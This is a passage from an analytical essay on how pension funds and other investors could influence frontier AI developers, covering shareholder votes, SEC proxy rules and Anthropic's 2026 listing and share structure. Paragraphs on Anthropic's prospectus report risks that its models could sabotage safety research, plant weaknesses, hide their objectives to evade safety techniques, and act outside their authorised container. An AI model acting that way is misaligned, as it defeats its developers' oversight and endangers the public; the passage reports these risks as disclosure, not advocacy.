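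The Carbon Disclosure Project grew out of investors' requests for comparable climate data, and thousands of companies now report through it. This shows that investors can create a reporting standard without a law. But companies can report their emissions and keep increasing them, and the project never made investment conditional on what companies report.

The third precedent, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), began in 1971 when American insurers merged their regional ratings bureaus. Insurers sent it their claims, and it combined them so that each company could price its policies more accurately. An insurer with 200 house fires a year learned a great deal from a pool of 50,000. Members of the compact could pool their exposures to an AI catastrophe, but they would have no record of losses to compare them with, so Friedman's description of the risk as "quantifiable" seems too optimistic.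 Pooled reports of near misses would be more useful, but the funds would have to get them from the developers.

### Whether developers need this money

Friedman puts the assets of sovereign wealth funds, public pension systems and large endowments at over $75 trillion, or about 70% of the world's annual output, and then describes investment institutions as owning most of the world economy. The comparison is misleading because annual output is a flow of income, not a stock of wealth. Listed shares alone are worth $150 trillion, and bonds, property and private companies add far more. The compact's founding group would also have only part of the $75 trillion.

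Suppose the members own 10% of investable wealth, and a developer worth $1 trillion fails its audit. The developer is as large as the 14 defence companies combined, so the same formula applies. Failing would add about $1 million a year to its cost of raising $50 billion. The developer would accept an audit that cost less than that, but it would be very unlikely to delay a model for six months to save $1 million.

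Several developers barely depend on outside investors. Alphabet and Meta can pay for much of their AI research from advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic have needed outside money, but much of it came from technology companies. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI by 2025, and Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic by the end of 2024 (a later section covers who bought Anthropic's shares when it went public). In September 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would spend much of it on Nvidia's chips. Governments can also provide money. Abu Dhabi's state-backed fund MGX has invested in OpenAI, and China would be unlikely to let its best developers fail because they didn't meet a foreign pension fund's audit rules.

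The compact could try to influence the companies that back AI developers. Its members own shares and bonds in Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, so they could demand that these companies fund only developers that have passed an audit. For shares they already hold, members would do this by voting, which is ordinary stewardship.

Data centres look more promising, because even the richest companies have begun to borrow for them. Meta raised about $27 billion for one site in Louisiana in 2025 through a deal with the asset manager Blue Owl, and institutions bought most of the debt. Pension funds and insurers supply much of the money for deals like this. Yet when Meta sold $30 billion of ordinary bonds that October, investors placed orders for about $125 billion. If investors had withheld a quarter of those orders, the rest would still have covered the sale about three times over.

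Withdrawing capital would hurt a smaller developer more, particularly one with no wealthy parent company and a large payment due soon. The compact would therefore put the most pressure on the weakest companies and might leave AI development to the strongest, which investors can influence least.

### Who would set the standard

Friedman starts from the premise that states can't agree on AI, but sovereign wealth funds belong to states. Abu Dhabi wants to become a centre for AI, and its funds would presumably resist any standard that slowed the developers they own. Norway suspended its ethical rules partly to protect its technology holdings. American public pension funds answer to state politicians who already disagree bitterly about climate votes. A standard acceptable to all these funds would probably be weak, while a strict one would attract few members and little capital.

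Members would also struggle to judge the quality of an audit. A pension fund with three stewardship staff can't tell whether a test for dangerous biological knowledge was thorough. It could rely on outside experts, but those with the best access to models often depend on the developers' goodwill and may not be invited back if they fail a model.

One solution is to borrow standards from governments. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk. Members could require every developer they finance to meet those obligations worldwide, whether or not it sells in Europe. Members would then not have to invent thresholds, and accusations of political bias would be less convincing. But the compact would depend on the governments that Friedman hoped to do without.

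### Benchmarking and antitrust

Friedman writes that there is "no antitrust risk", because the compact would share data through a neutral non-profit, as ISO does. He is mostly right about the benchmarks, which would combine figures on funds' past exposure rather than developers' future plans. But in 2023 American regulators withdrew guidance that had treated many exchanges of anonymised data as safe, so using a neutral intermediary does not rule out antitrust risk.

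ISO is also a poor precedent. American insurers have a partial exemption from federal antitrust law where states regulate their business, and investors have nothing similar. Despite the exemption, nineteen states sued ISO, along with insurers and reinsurers, accusing them of conspiring to restrict the kinds of liability cover that businesses could buy. In *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993), the Supreme Court allowed claims of an illegal boycott to proceed, because the exemption doesn't cover boycotts.

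The risk in Friedman's plan comes from its last step, in which funds promise one another to refuse capital to any developer that fails an audit. A developer could call this a boycott, even if the body that collects the data is neutral. As with joint votes, the funds would be safer if each decided alone whether to apply the audit standard, but then a fund that turned down a profitable bond issue couldn't count on the others to do the same.

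## AI resolutions at Alphabet, Meta and other listed companies

Alphabet and Meta have little need for pension funds' money, but most large pension funds own shares in both companies, usually through an index, and can vote at their annual meetings. Since 2023, shareholders have voted on dozens of resolutions about AI, almost all concerning data, misinformation, human rights or the board's responsibilities. The founders of Alphabet and Meta have enough votes to defeat any resolution they oppose, but the AI resolutions at both companies in 2026 would have failed even without the founders' votes.

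### From misinformation to training data

In December 2023, about a fifth of the votes at Microsoft supported a report on how generative AI might spread misinformation. Shareholders filed similar proposals at Meta and Alphabet in 2024. That year a proposal asking Apple to be more open about its use of AI won 37.5% of the vote, according to ESG Investor's *Governance Concerns Outstripped by AI Ambition*. A proposal by the trade union federation AFL-CIO for a board committee on AI at Amazon won about a tenth. In December 2024, Microsoft's shareholders rejected three more proposals on AI risks and one on military uses of the company's technology (GeekWire's *Microsoft shareholders reject proposals to further study AI's risks to its business*).

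The table adds more recent votes, with figures from Microsoft's *2025 Final Proxy Voting Results* (2025), Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), and *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), a data vendor's analysis of Alphabet's filings. The last column is an estimate that assumes everyone with ten-vote shares voted as the board recommended.

| Company | Year | Request | Support | Support without ten-vote shares |
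|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 2024 | Report on its use of AI | 37.5% | No such shares |
| Microsoft | 2025 | Report on data operations in human rights hotspots | 27.5% | No such shares |
| Microsoft | 2025 | Report on data used to train AI | 13.4% | No such shares |
| Alphabet | 2026 | Report on data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet | 2026 | Outside assessment of AI misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
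| Alphabet | 2026 | AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Meta | 2026 | Report on data used to train AI | 10.2% | 33.0% |
| Meta | 2026 | Assessment of data collected from AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.4% |

The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, filed all three proposals on training data. In its appeal to Microsoft's shareholders, it asked for a yearly report on the risks that unethical or improper use of outside data poses to the company and to "public welfare" (National Legal and Policy Center, 2025). Other conservative proposals won far less support. One on AI censorship won 0.7% of the vote at Microsoft, and one on viewpoint diversity won 0.2% at Alphabet. Large investors seem to have judged the proposals more by what they requested than by who filed them.

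The proposal on Alphabet's audit committee came from SHARE, a Canadian non-profit acting for the United Church of Canada's pension plan. It covered AI risks that might affect the human rights of users and others, according to PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment*. Alphabet replied that it had set up a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, which probably explains much of the low vote. The committee met once that year.

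Human rights proposals won more support at Microsoft. Two each received more than a quarter of the vote in 2025, after a summer of protests over the Israeli military's use of the company's technology, GeekWire reported. Microsoft's shareholders will next vote on December 8, 2026, according to the company's *Annual Meeting* (2026).

### Few questions about catastrophe

The proxy adviser ISS reviewed AI-related proposals at American companies from 2022 to mid-2025. Mishra's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* lists 13 subjects the proposals covered, including water use, child safety, targeted advertising and weapons development. The list, which isn't exhaustive, doesn't mention AI-assisted pandemics or losing control of AI systems. None of the 20 shareholder proposals at Alphabet and Meta in 2026 directly addressed these risks either.

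Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) includes shareholder proposals on antisemitism, visas and executive pay, but none on the risks of superintelligence. This is odd given how openly the companies describe their plans. In the same document, Meta's lead independent director wrote that the board had worked with management on the company's vision "to develop personal superintelligence".

One likely reason is that existing harms are easier to document. The National Legal and Policy Center could cite a €1.2 billion European privacy fine when it asked about Meta's data, but a resolution about losing control of a superintelligence would have no comparable fine to cite. Another is that many sponsors are churches, unions and campaign groups that have extended their long-standing concerns to AI.

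SHARE's *Investor Briefing on Responsible AI* (2026) distinguishes risks to individual companies from systemic risks that affect assets across sectors. But no AI resolution in the table relied mainly on the argument that a company's conduct could harm shareholders' other holdings, as the antibiotic resolutions at McDonald's did. It is therefore hard to tell how diversified investors would vote if asked to accept lower returns from an AI developer to protect the rest of their portfolios.

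### Meta's meeting in May 2026

Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of Meta's votes but only about 13% of the economic interest, according to Railpen's *Pre-declaration* (2026). Ordinary Class A shares carry one vote each, while Class B shares, nearly all of which are Zuckerberg's, carry ten.

A shareholder proposal urged Meta's board to oversee an assessment of how the company collects people's conversations with AI chatbots to personalise advertising and content, according to PRI's *Board Oversight of Data Protection Assessment*. Meta reported 328 million votes for the proposal and 4,629 million against, or 6.6% support.

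The Class B shares at the meeting carried 3,423 million votes. If all of these opposed the proposal, other shareholders cast 1,206 million votes against it, and support among them was

328 / (328 + 1,206) = 21.4%.

Even if the other shareholders had cast all of their roughly 1,545 million votes for the proposal, it would have lost with 31% of the total.

Subtracting the Class B votes also changes the outcome of three other proposals. A request to give every share one vote officially won 26.5%, but about 85% without those votes. Support for a yearly vote on executives' pay rises from 27% to about 87%, and support for publishing future results separately for each class of share rises from 20% to about 65%. *Meta AGM Results*, a newsletter on corporate governance, got nearly the same figures by removing only Zuckerberg's votes. The adjusted figures are estimates because Meta doesn't publish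 results by share class.

Founder control therefore decided the votes on shareholders' rights but not those on AI. The request about training data would have lost by two to one even without founder control. At Microsoft, where no founder has extra votes, the request about training data won only 13% of the vote, less than half its estimated support among outside shareholders at Meta. Investors may trust Microsoft more with personal data, but the comparison suggests that equal voting rights alone wouldn't get AI resolutions passed.

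Meta's board opposed all ten shareholder proposals. It called the proposed report on training data unnecessary because Meta already reviews the risks of new products, explains its use of data in its privacy policy, and works with outside bodies, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group focused on the safety of the most capable models.

### How Norway's fund voted

Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, published its voting intentions before the meeting. It supported five of the ten shareholder proposals:

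- one vote per share,
- separate results for each class of share,
- a report on Meta's human rights checks,
- a report on antisemitism and hate on its platforms, and
- the chatbot assessment.

It opposed the report on training data because it saw no significant gaps in how Meta managed or reported that risk. It also withheld its vote from one director, John Elkann, who it thought didn't have enough time for the job, but voted to re-elect Zuckerberg.

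This was an unusual amount of dissent for a fund that followed boards' recommendations on 94% of resolutions in 2025. According to The Next Web's *Norway's $2.3 trillion wealth fund objects to John Elkann's reappointment* (2026), the fund owned 1.2% of Meta's shares but had only 0.5% of the votes. That is roughly 28 million votes, about one in twelve of those cast for the chatbot proposal.

Other institutions don't seem to have followed the fund's lead here, though The Next Web reported that they often do. A similar proposal on antisemitism won nearly 47% of independent votes in 2025, but the 2026 version won only about 21%, even though the fund publicly supported it. The proposal on training data, which the fund opposed, did better than the chatbot proposal it supported.

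At Alphabet a few days later, Norges Bank Investment Management again split its votes on AI, supporting the proposal for an outside assessment of misinformation but opposing those on training data and the audit committee. As at Meta, its reasons were that it considers reasonable requests for disclosure where a company's reporting falls short, and rejects proposals where it sees no serious gap or where they would impose a strategy on the company.

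The fund also backed equal voting rights at Alphabet, as nearly all outside shareholders apparently did. The proposal won 31% of the vote, or an estimated 96% without the Class B shares. Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023) shows that it had won 31% three years earlier too. Outside shareholders have told the company almost unanimously that they want equal votes, and the founders have kept their extra ones. (Anthropic's founders also have special voting rights, which the next section covers.)

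### When harm triggers a vote

An investor with a written policy on AI can vote against the directors responsible for a problem without waiting for someone to file a resolution. Two American public pension funds, one in San Francisco and one in Vermont, had adopted such policies by February 2026. Majority Action's *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026) compares their policies with that of Railpen, which runs British railway workers' pensions.

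San Francisco's fund expects boards to understand AI risks and explain how they oversee them, but it generally won't vote on that basis unless poor oversight has already caused "material harm to shareholders". The fund's wording closely follows guidelines that the proxy adviser Glass Lewis introduced for 2025. Vermont also reviews directors case by case after shareholders have been harmed.

Suppose criminals use an AI developer's model to shut down payment systems across a continent. The average company loses 10% of its value, but the developer's own shares recover within a week because customers still need its models. The two American funds could lose billions of dollars across their portfolios, but it isn't clear that their policies would count those losses as harm to the developer's shareholders.

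Railpen's policy is broader. Railpen would consider voting against the responsible director if there was evidence of "egregious social impact" and inadequate governance, whether or not the company's shareholders lost money. It would also consider supporting resolutions on matters such as board oversight, human rights and misinformation, even if no harm had yet occurred.

Railpen, which manages more than £34 billion for over 350,000 members, describes itself in *Achieving effective AI governance* as a universal owner with a duty to act on risks to the whole economy. The document, written with the consultancy Chronos Sustainability, gives investors a framework for checking how AI fits a company's strategy, how the company oversees AI and manages the risks, and what it reports.

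Even so, Railpen concentrates on short- and medium-term risks, because it considers AI's long-term capabilities and risks "virtually unknown". Its voting policy mentions discrimination, misinformation, privacy, emissions and job losses, but not loss of control. This focus is understandable for a pension fund whose stewardship staff aren't AI experts, and Railpen promises to monitor longer-term developments. But the universal-owner argument is strongest for disasters large enough to hurt every holding at once, and Railpen has postponed most of its work on those.

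Its financial examples are also about risks to developers themselves, and have little to do with the damage AI could cause to the rest of a fund's portfolio. Alphabet's shares fell 9% in a day, losing about $100 billion in value, after its chatbot Bard made a factual error. A regulator fined OpenAI €15 million over its handling of personal data.

All three voting policies are also poorly suited to catastrophic risk because they call for votes against directors only after harm has happened. This can work for privacy breaches, where the response to one scandal may prevent another. But a vote would come too late to prevent a disaster that halves the value of a pension fund or causes human extinction.

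### Legal & General, Norway and the largest American managers

In 2023, the British asset manager Legal & General and Norges Bank Investment Management both set out what they expected of companies on AI. Legal & General wants each company to name a director or committee responsible for AI, train the board at least once a year, and identify its high-risk systems. It also wants companies with such systems to consider outside assessments.

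Norges Bank Investment Management goes further in some respects. It expects effective human control of AI, independent checks of AI systems, and extra controls on systems that could pose "particularly severe risks to people, society or business outcomes". A shareholder proposal for outside safety tests of a frontier model would fit these expectations well, but nobody filed one at Alphabet or Meta in 2026.

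Majority Action found that none of the 25 largest asset managers or 25 largest public pension funds in the United States explicitly mentioned AI in their voting policies. It attributes this partly to narrow interpretations of fiduciary duty and political attacks on ESG investing. The law gives British and other European investors more freedom to consider such issues, and the European Union's AI Act requires companies to carry out some AI governance.

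Majority Action campaigns for investors to do more about AI, so it has a reason to emphasise the gap. An investor without a written policy can still vote on AI or raise it privately with companies. For example, California's teachers' pension fund, CalSTRS, one of the largest in the country, met executives of 18 companies in 2025 to ask how AI was affecting their workers. Majority Action also found more support for AI proposals than the official results suggest. Of 18 AI-related proposals that shareholders voted on in the 2025 season, eight won more than 20% of independent votes and five won more than 30%.

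Private meetings have mostly covered the same subjects as the resolutions. The Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI, a group whose members managed over $8.5 trillion in early 2024, asks technology companies for published principles, board oversight and human rights assessments. The asset manager Federated Hermes concentrates on companies that build applications, because it thinks these companies will determine how most people use AI. This focus makes sense for bias or misleading advice but is less useful against loss of control, since a company that builds an application on someone else's model usually can't decide how the developer trained it.

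*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that frontier AI developers publish who makes the important decisions and keep a register of those decisions. Investors could ask developers for this directly. They would run less antitrust risk than if they asked for launch dates, because rivals would learn about a developer's governance rather than its technical capabilities.

### New limits on resolutions

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates which shareholder proposals an American company must put on its ballot. A company can leave out a proposal about its ordinary business unless the proposal raises a significant policy issue. In February 2025 the SEC's staff made exclusion easier by issuing Staff Legal Bulletin 14M, under which they consider whether the issue is significant for that particular company instead of for society generally.

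Mishra reports that the number of environmental and social proposals on ballots fell sharply that season, partly because of the bulletin, but the number of AI proposals didn't. This is probably because a company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on AI can't easily argue that AI is insignificant to its business.

In November 2025 the SEC's staff went further and announced that they would stop ruling on most requests to exclude proposals during the 2025–26 season. Companies had normally asked the staff to confirm that they could leave a proposal out. Under the change, a company could usually decide for itself, and a shareholder who disagreed might have to sue, which a small investor such as a church pension plan with $50,000 of Alphabet shares is unlikely to do over one resolution.

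The rules also let companies exclude proposals that would micromanage them. A request to delay a named model for six months would directly reduce the danger, but it would probably count as micromanagement. A request for a report on how the company tests its models is more likely to reach a shareholder vote.

Proposals that do reach a vote need enough support to come back. Under thresholds that the SEC adopted in 2020, a company can generally exclude a proposal if shareholders have voted on the same subject in the past five years and the latest vote fell below

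- 5%, after one vote,
- 15%, after two votes, or
- 25%, after three or more.

The thresholds for resubmitting a proposal count all votes, including the founder's. At Meta, where outside shareholders cast at most about 31% of the votes in May 2026, a proposal would need roughly 16% of those outside votes to return after its first vote, 48% after its second and 80% after its third. At a company with one vote per share, the figures are 5%, 15% and 25%.

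Founder control can keep a subject off the ballot as well as defeat it, and this may already affect the proposal on training data at Alphabet. The proposal won 12.3% of the vote in 2025 and 12.2% in 2026. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats it as eligible to return in 2027, but it appears to fall short of the 15% it needs after two votes, even though more than a third of outside votes supported it.

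### Proxy advisers under pressure

Republican politicians accuse ISS and Glass Lewis, the two main proxy advisers, of promoting environmental and social causes at investors' expense. The Federal Trade Commission opened an antitrust investigation into both firms in November 2025, and in December President Trump ordered three federal agencies to curb the advisers' influence.

Two large clients, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo, announced in January 2026 that they would replace the advisers with internal AI systems, according to Majority Action. Glass Lewis plans to stop offering its standard voting guidelines after the 2026 season and instead help clients write their own. The guidelines include its policy on boards' oversight of AI, so small funds that adopted that policy by default will have to choose their own.

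Brian Daly, an SEC official, has suggested that AI agents could both recommend votes and cast them. This has some appeal for a small universal owner, because the owner could write down how much weight it gives to system-level risk and have an AI system apply that policy at every shareholder meeting, which its staff could not do themselves.

If developers train an AI voting system mainly on past votes and companies' financial results, it will probably reproduce the habit of judging each company separately. Majority Action also warns of factual errors, hidden biases and unclear responsibility when a client asks why the fund voted as it did. A conflict of interest could arise if a pension fund used an AI developer's model to decide how to vote at that developer's meeting. Investors could reduce this problem by leaving such votes to their staff.

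### Investors outside the annual meeting

Researchers have begun to ask investors what else they could do. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Role of Investors in AI Governance*, published in April 2026, draws on six roundtables with 62 institutional investors and 60 interviews. The investors came from 12 countries in Europe, North America and Asia, and most worked in stewardship teams that deal with listed shares. They discussed which real-world aims investors could pursue, what specific actions they could take, and what would help them.

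The Oxford researchers observed that people who work on AI governance pay little attention to investors. Their study should help to correct that, though its participants attended a roundtable on AI governance and are probably more willing to act than their colleagues. The study also focuses on listed companies because that is where stewardship teams can vote, but those votes can't win at Alphabet and Meta, and the teams may have more influence over AI elsewhere.

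Governments could impose rules that a founder can't vote down, but investors have had little presence in discussions of those rules. In 2026 the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day meeting in Geneva. Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams, who work for the investor network PRI, reported that investors were largely absent from the stage. At the meeting, the United States opposed centralised governance of AI through the UN, while China supported it.

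Investors' absence doesn't seem to come from a lack of concern. At a PRI event in London, 66% of poll respondents thought AI posed at least as much downside risk as climate change over the next five years. Attendees at such events aren't typical investors, but they are the most likely to lobby for new rules.

Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams suggest that investors could supply evidence of how AI risks affect companies and markets, which policymakers at the dialogue said they needed. Because the clearest evidence of a risk often arrives only after the damage, they want investors to offer useful evidence early, even if it is incomplete. For example, a pension fund could give a regulator its estimate of what a month without payment systems would cost its portfolio. It could do this without winning a shareholder vote or persuading a founder. The next Global Dialogue takes place in New York in May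 2027.

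## Anthropic's stock market listing

Investors might have more influence over a company that is raising money from them than over Alphabet or Meta, whose founders they can't outvote. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. A few weeks earlier, it had told prospective buyers that its technology could pose existential risks to humanity, but they still bought about $81 billion of its shares.

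### A record sale

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially sent the SEC a draft of its Form S-1, the registration statement that contains the prospectus. It published the document on October 26. On November 10 it proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026). Strong demand allowed Anthropic to sell more shares at a higher price. It set the price at $83 on November 18, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), and trading began on the Nasdaq the next day.

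The first 980 million shares raised $81.3 billion. This beat the $75 billion record SpaceX set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The banks handling the sale then used an option to buy another 147 million shares, which brought the total to $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of this, and existing shareholders who sold shares received the rest (Anthropic, 2026). Seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares.

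*Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) reports that the shares closed at $97 on their first day, valuing the company at $1.3 trillion. AP had reported a valuation of $1.5 trillion at the lower price of $83, probably because it counted shares that employees can still acquire through options and other awards.

A fund that refused to buy shares in this sale withheld new money from Anthropic, but a boycott would have needed a great many investors to have much effect. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic already had $131 billion on hand. Buyers also took about a fifth more shares than Anthropic had planned to sell, even before the banks used their option to buy more.

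### What Anthropic told buyers about catastrophe

According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in the company's filing cover risks. Like most companies, Anthropic warned buyers about competition and regulation, but it also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern.

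Some of the warnings describe how the company could lose control of its own work. Claude models write a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. A model with the wrong goals could sabotage that research, plant weaknesses in the company's systems, or influence the training of later models. Anthropic also disclosed that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by hiding their objectives, which may make it harder for the company to measure whether they behave as intended.

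For a diversified investor, Anthropic's most important warning to buyers is that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. If an incident did $3 trillion of damage and the company paid out its entire $1.3 trillion value, the other $1.7 trillion would still fall on everyone else, including the other companies in the shareholders' portfolios. This is an externality like the factory's pollution, but Anthropic disclosed it in advance to the people buying its shares.

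Companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly so that shareholders can't later sue them for hiding something, which means a warning there isn't a forecast. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, which is much stronger than anything Nolan quotes from the filing. Nolan calls the disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public, while Mowshowitz thinks they play the danger down. In his reading, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most problems with its models' goals as ordinary engineering, and understates its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Both could be right, because the filing may be alarming by the standards of a prospectus but milder than Anthropic's usual statements about AI.

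Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic's business plan is built around recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Anthropic argues that it will lose to its rivals without this. Amodei has called for the whole industry to slow down, but Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators even if other developers do not, and will take the other steps only if they join in. A shareholder who asked for a six-month delay would therefore probably be told that rivals would undo the benefit, which is the objection from the earlier break-even calculation.

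Anthropic has already lost business over at least one decision it made on principle. It refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated it a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The company told investors that customers might delay or cancel purchases because of the dispute.

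Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, thinks the company has been less forthcoming about incidents with its models. In July Anthropic disclosed several cybersecurity incidents involving its models, and Casar wrote to ask for details. In a second letter, Casar (2026) called its answers insufficient. Anthropic hadn't released the logs he wanted or told him how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised container, the restricted computing environment meant to hold it.

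### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of shares, and the public could buy only one of them (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The table follows the description in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders | One per share | Yes |
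| N | Business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, the legal form that The Shareholder Commons had suggested to McDonald's. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. They could therefore accept lower profits to make a model safer without having to argue that shareholders would eventually profit from it.

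*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company and with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security.

Shareholders elect the other three directors, but the founders' single Class F share always carries 50.1% of the votes. Pension funds therefore couldn't remove one of these three without the founders' agreement, even if every other shareholder voted with them. Pension funds can't vote on the trust's four directors.

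Investors who bought in November own about 8% of Anthropic's roughly 13.4 billion shares. They would have about 4% of the general votes if every Class A and Class N share could vote. Their actual percentage is somewhat higher because Class N shares don't vote, but this doesn't change the result.

According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and it will run the company only once enough founders have left. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of large American pension funds and other investors, has long asked companies that list with unequal votes to end them within seven years. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to keep their unequal votes indefinitely.

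### What ordinary shareholders can still do

Under SEC rules from 2020, a shareholder can file a resolution after holding $25,000 of shares for a year, or a smaller amount for longer, so people who bought Anthropic shares in November will generally have to wait until November 2027. Resubmitting a resolution is easier than at Meta. If the founders oppose it and everyone votes, it needs 10% of the other votes the first time to be eligible for resubmission, 30% the second time and 50% the third.

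Delaware law also lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation sue to make the directors balance the three interests, a right that Meta's shareholders don't have. At a listed company, anyone who owns at least $2 million of shares can sue. That is about 21,000 Anthropic shares at the first day's closing price, which even a small pension fund could afford. People whom the company harms can't bring such a claim unless they own enough shares.

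This right is probably more useful as a threat than in court. The law protects directors if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and reached a decision that a person of sound judgement could approve. Directors who discussed the danger of a new model and released it anyway would usually be protected, but those who never discussed the danger might not be. The right could therefore at least help to ensure that boards have that discussion.

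Shareholders can also sell their shares, or sue if the prospectus misled them. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which lets it opt out of some of the exchange's rules on independent directors.

### Protection from shareholders, or from accountability

One argument for the structure is that shareholders often push companies to take more risk. Elliott, the hedge fund that pressed BP for higher returns, could buy every Class A share in Anthropic and still be unable to elect any directors.

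Outside shareholders at Alphabet and Meta have given AI resolutions little support, which strengthens this case. If Anthropic had given every share one vote, shareholders might well have used those votes to favour faster releases.

Anthropic's spending commitments add to the pressure for profit from shareholders. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by early November the company had promised to spend $895.4 billion on computing power. Its revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. If a model needed six more months of testing, Anthropic would still have to pay its computing bills during that time.

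Employees also have a large personal stake. Bot Mutiny lists options and other awards covering about 2.8 billion more shares, which would be worth $276 billion at $97 each, before subtracting the cost of exercising the options. Many employees joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, and their votes may reflect that. But employees can help the founders overrule the trust, and they will generally be richer if the share price rises.

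Critics of the structure object that nobody outside it can correct a mistake. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character. He had also seen nothing in the prospectus that requires management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

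For an investor worried about catastrophe, the structure is probably better at present than one vote per share, because the trust and founders seem more cautious than the average shareholder. But if the trustees or founders change their minds or leave, a pension fund that wants caution will have almost no way to replace them.

### How OpenAI's investors helped to reverse a board's decision

Formal control can also give less power than it appears to, as OpenAI's directors found in November 2023. OpenAI was then a non-profit that controlled a commercial subsidiary. Investors in the subsidiary couldn't vote on the non-profit's board, which was supposed to put the mission ahead of profit. On November 17 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

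Altman returned within days. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to him and any employees who followed, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many also had money at stake, because the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Most of the directors who had dismissed Altman then left the board.

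Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, so it would be wrong to treat this as investors defeating a safety decision. The investors' part is also hard to separate from the employees', since each group made the other's threat more credible. But the investors had plenty of influence without any votes, because OpenAI needed Microsoft's money and computers, and Microsoft could hire OpenAI's staff.

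Pension funds have no such leverage. At Anthropic, the investors most like Microsoft in 2023 are the chip and cloud companies that bought the Class N shares. They can't vote, but they supply much of what the company needs to train and run its models. If the trust's directors tried to stop a profitable release, these suppliers might have more influence than all the pension fund shareholders.

OpenAI has since changed its structure. Its commercial arm became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of it and can appoint and remove every director. The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. These formal powers are clearer than those Frazier found in Anthropic's prospectus. But in practice, Altman or someone he designates first decides whether a model is safe enough,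 and many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board.

OpenAI was still private when Anthropic listed, but the prospect of its share sale had already drawn objections. Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* reports that a group of state attorneys general asked the SEC to examine the company. Austin Knudsen of Montana was concerned about OpenAI's leadership and what a listing could mean for public pension funds. Montana is one of the states suing BlackRock for putting too much pressure on coal companies, so even officials who dislike investor activism seem to worry about owning an AI developer they can't influence.

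### Union funds and New York City ask for a delay

SOC Investment Group led the most persistent campaign against Anthropic's listing. SOC, formerly CtW Investment Group, works with pension funds sponsored by trade unions, according to News Anarchist's *Advocacy Group With Ties To Lefty Unions Targets SpaceX IPO* (2026), a hostile article about an earlier SOC letter. The letter asked regulators to check SpaceX's accounts, its auditor's independence and its dealings with Musk's other companies, whereas SOC's stated concern about Anthropic was safety.

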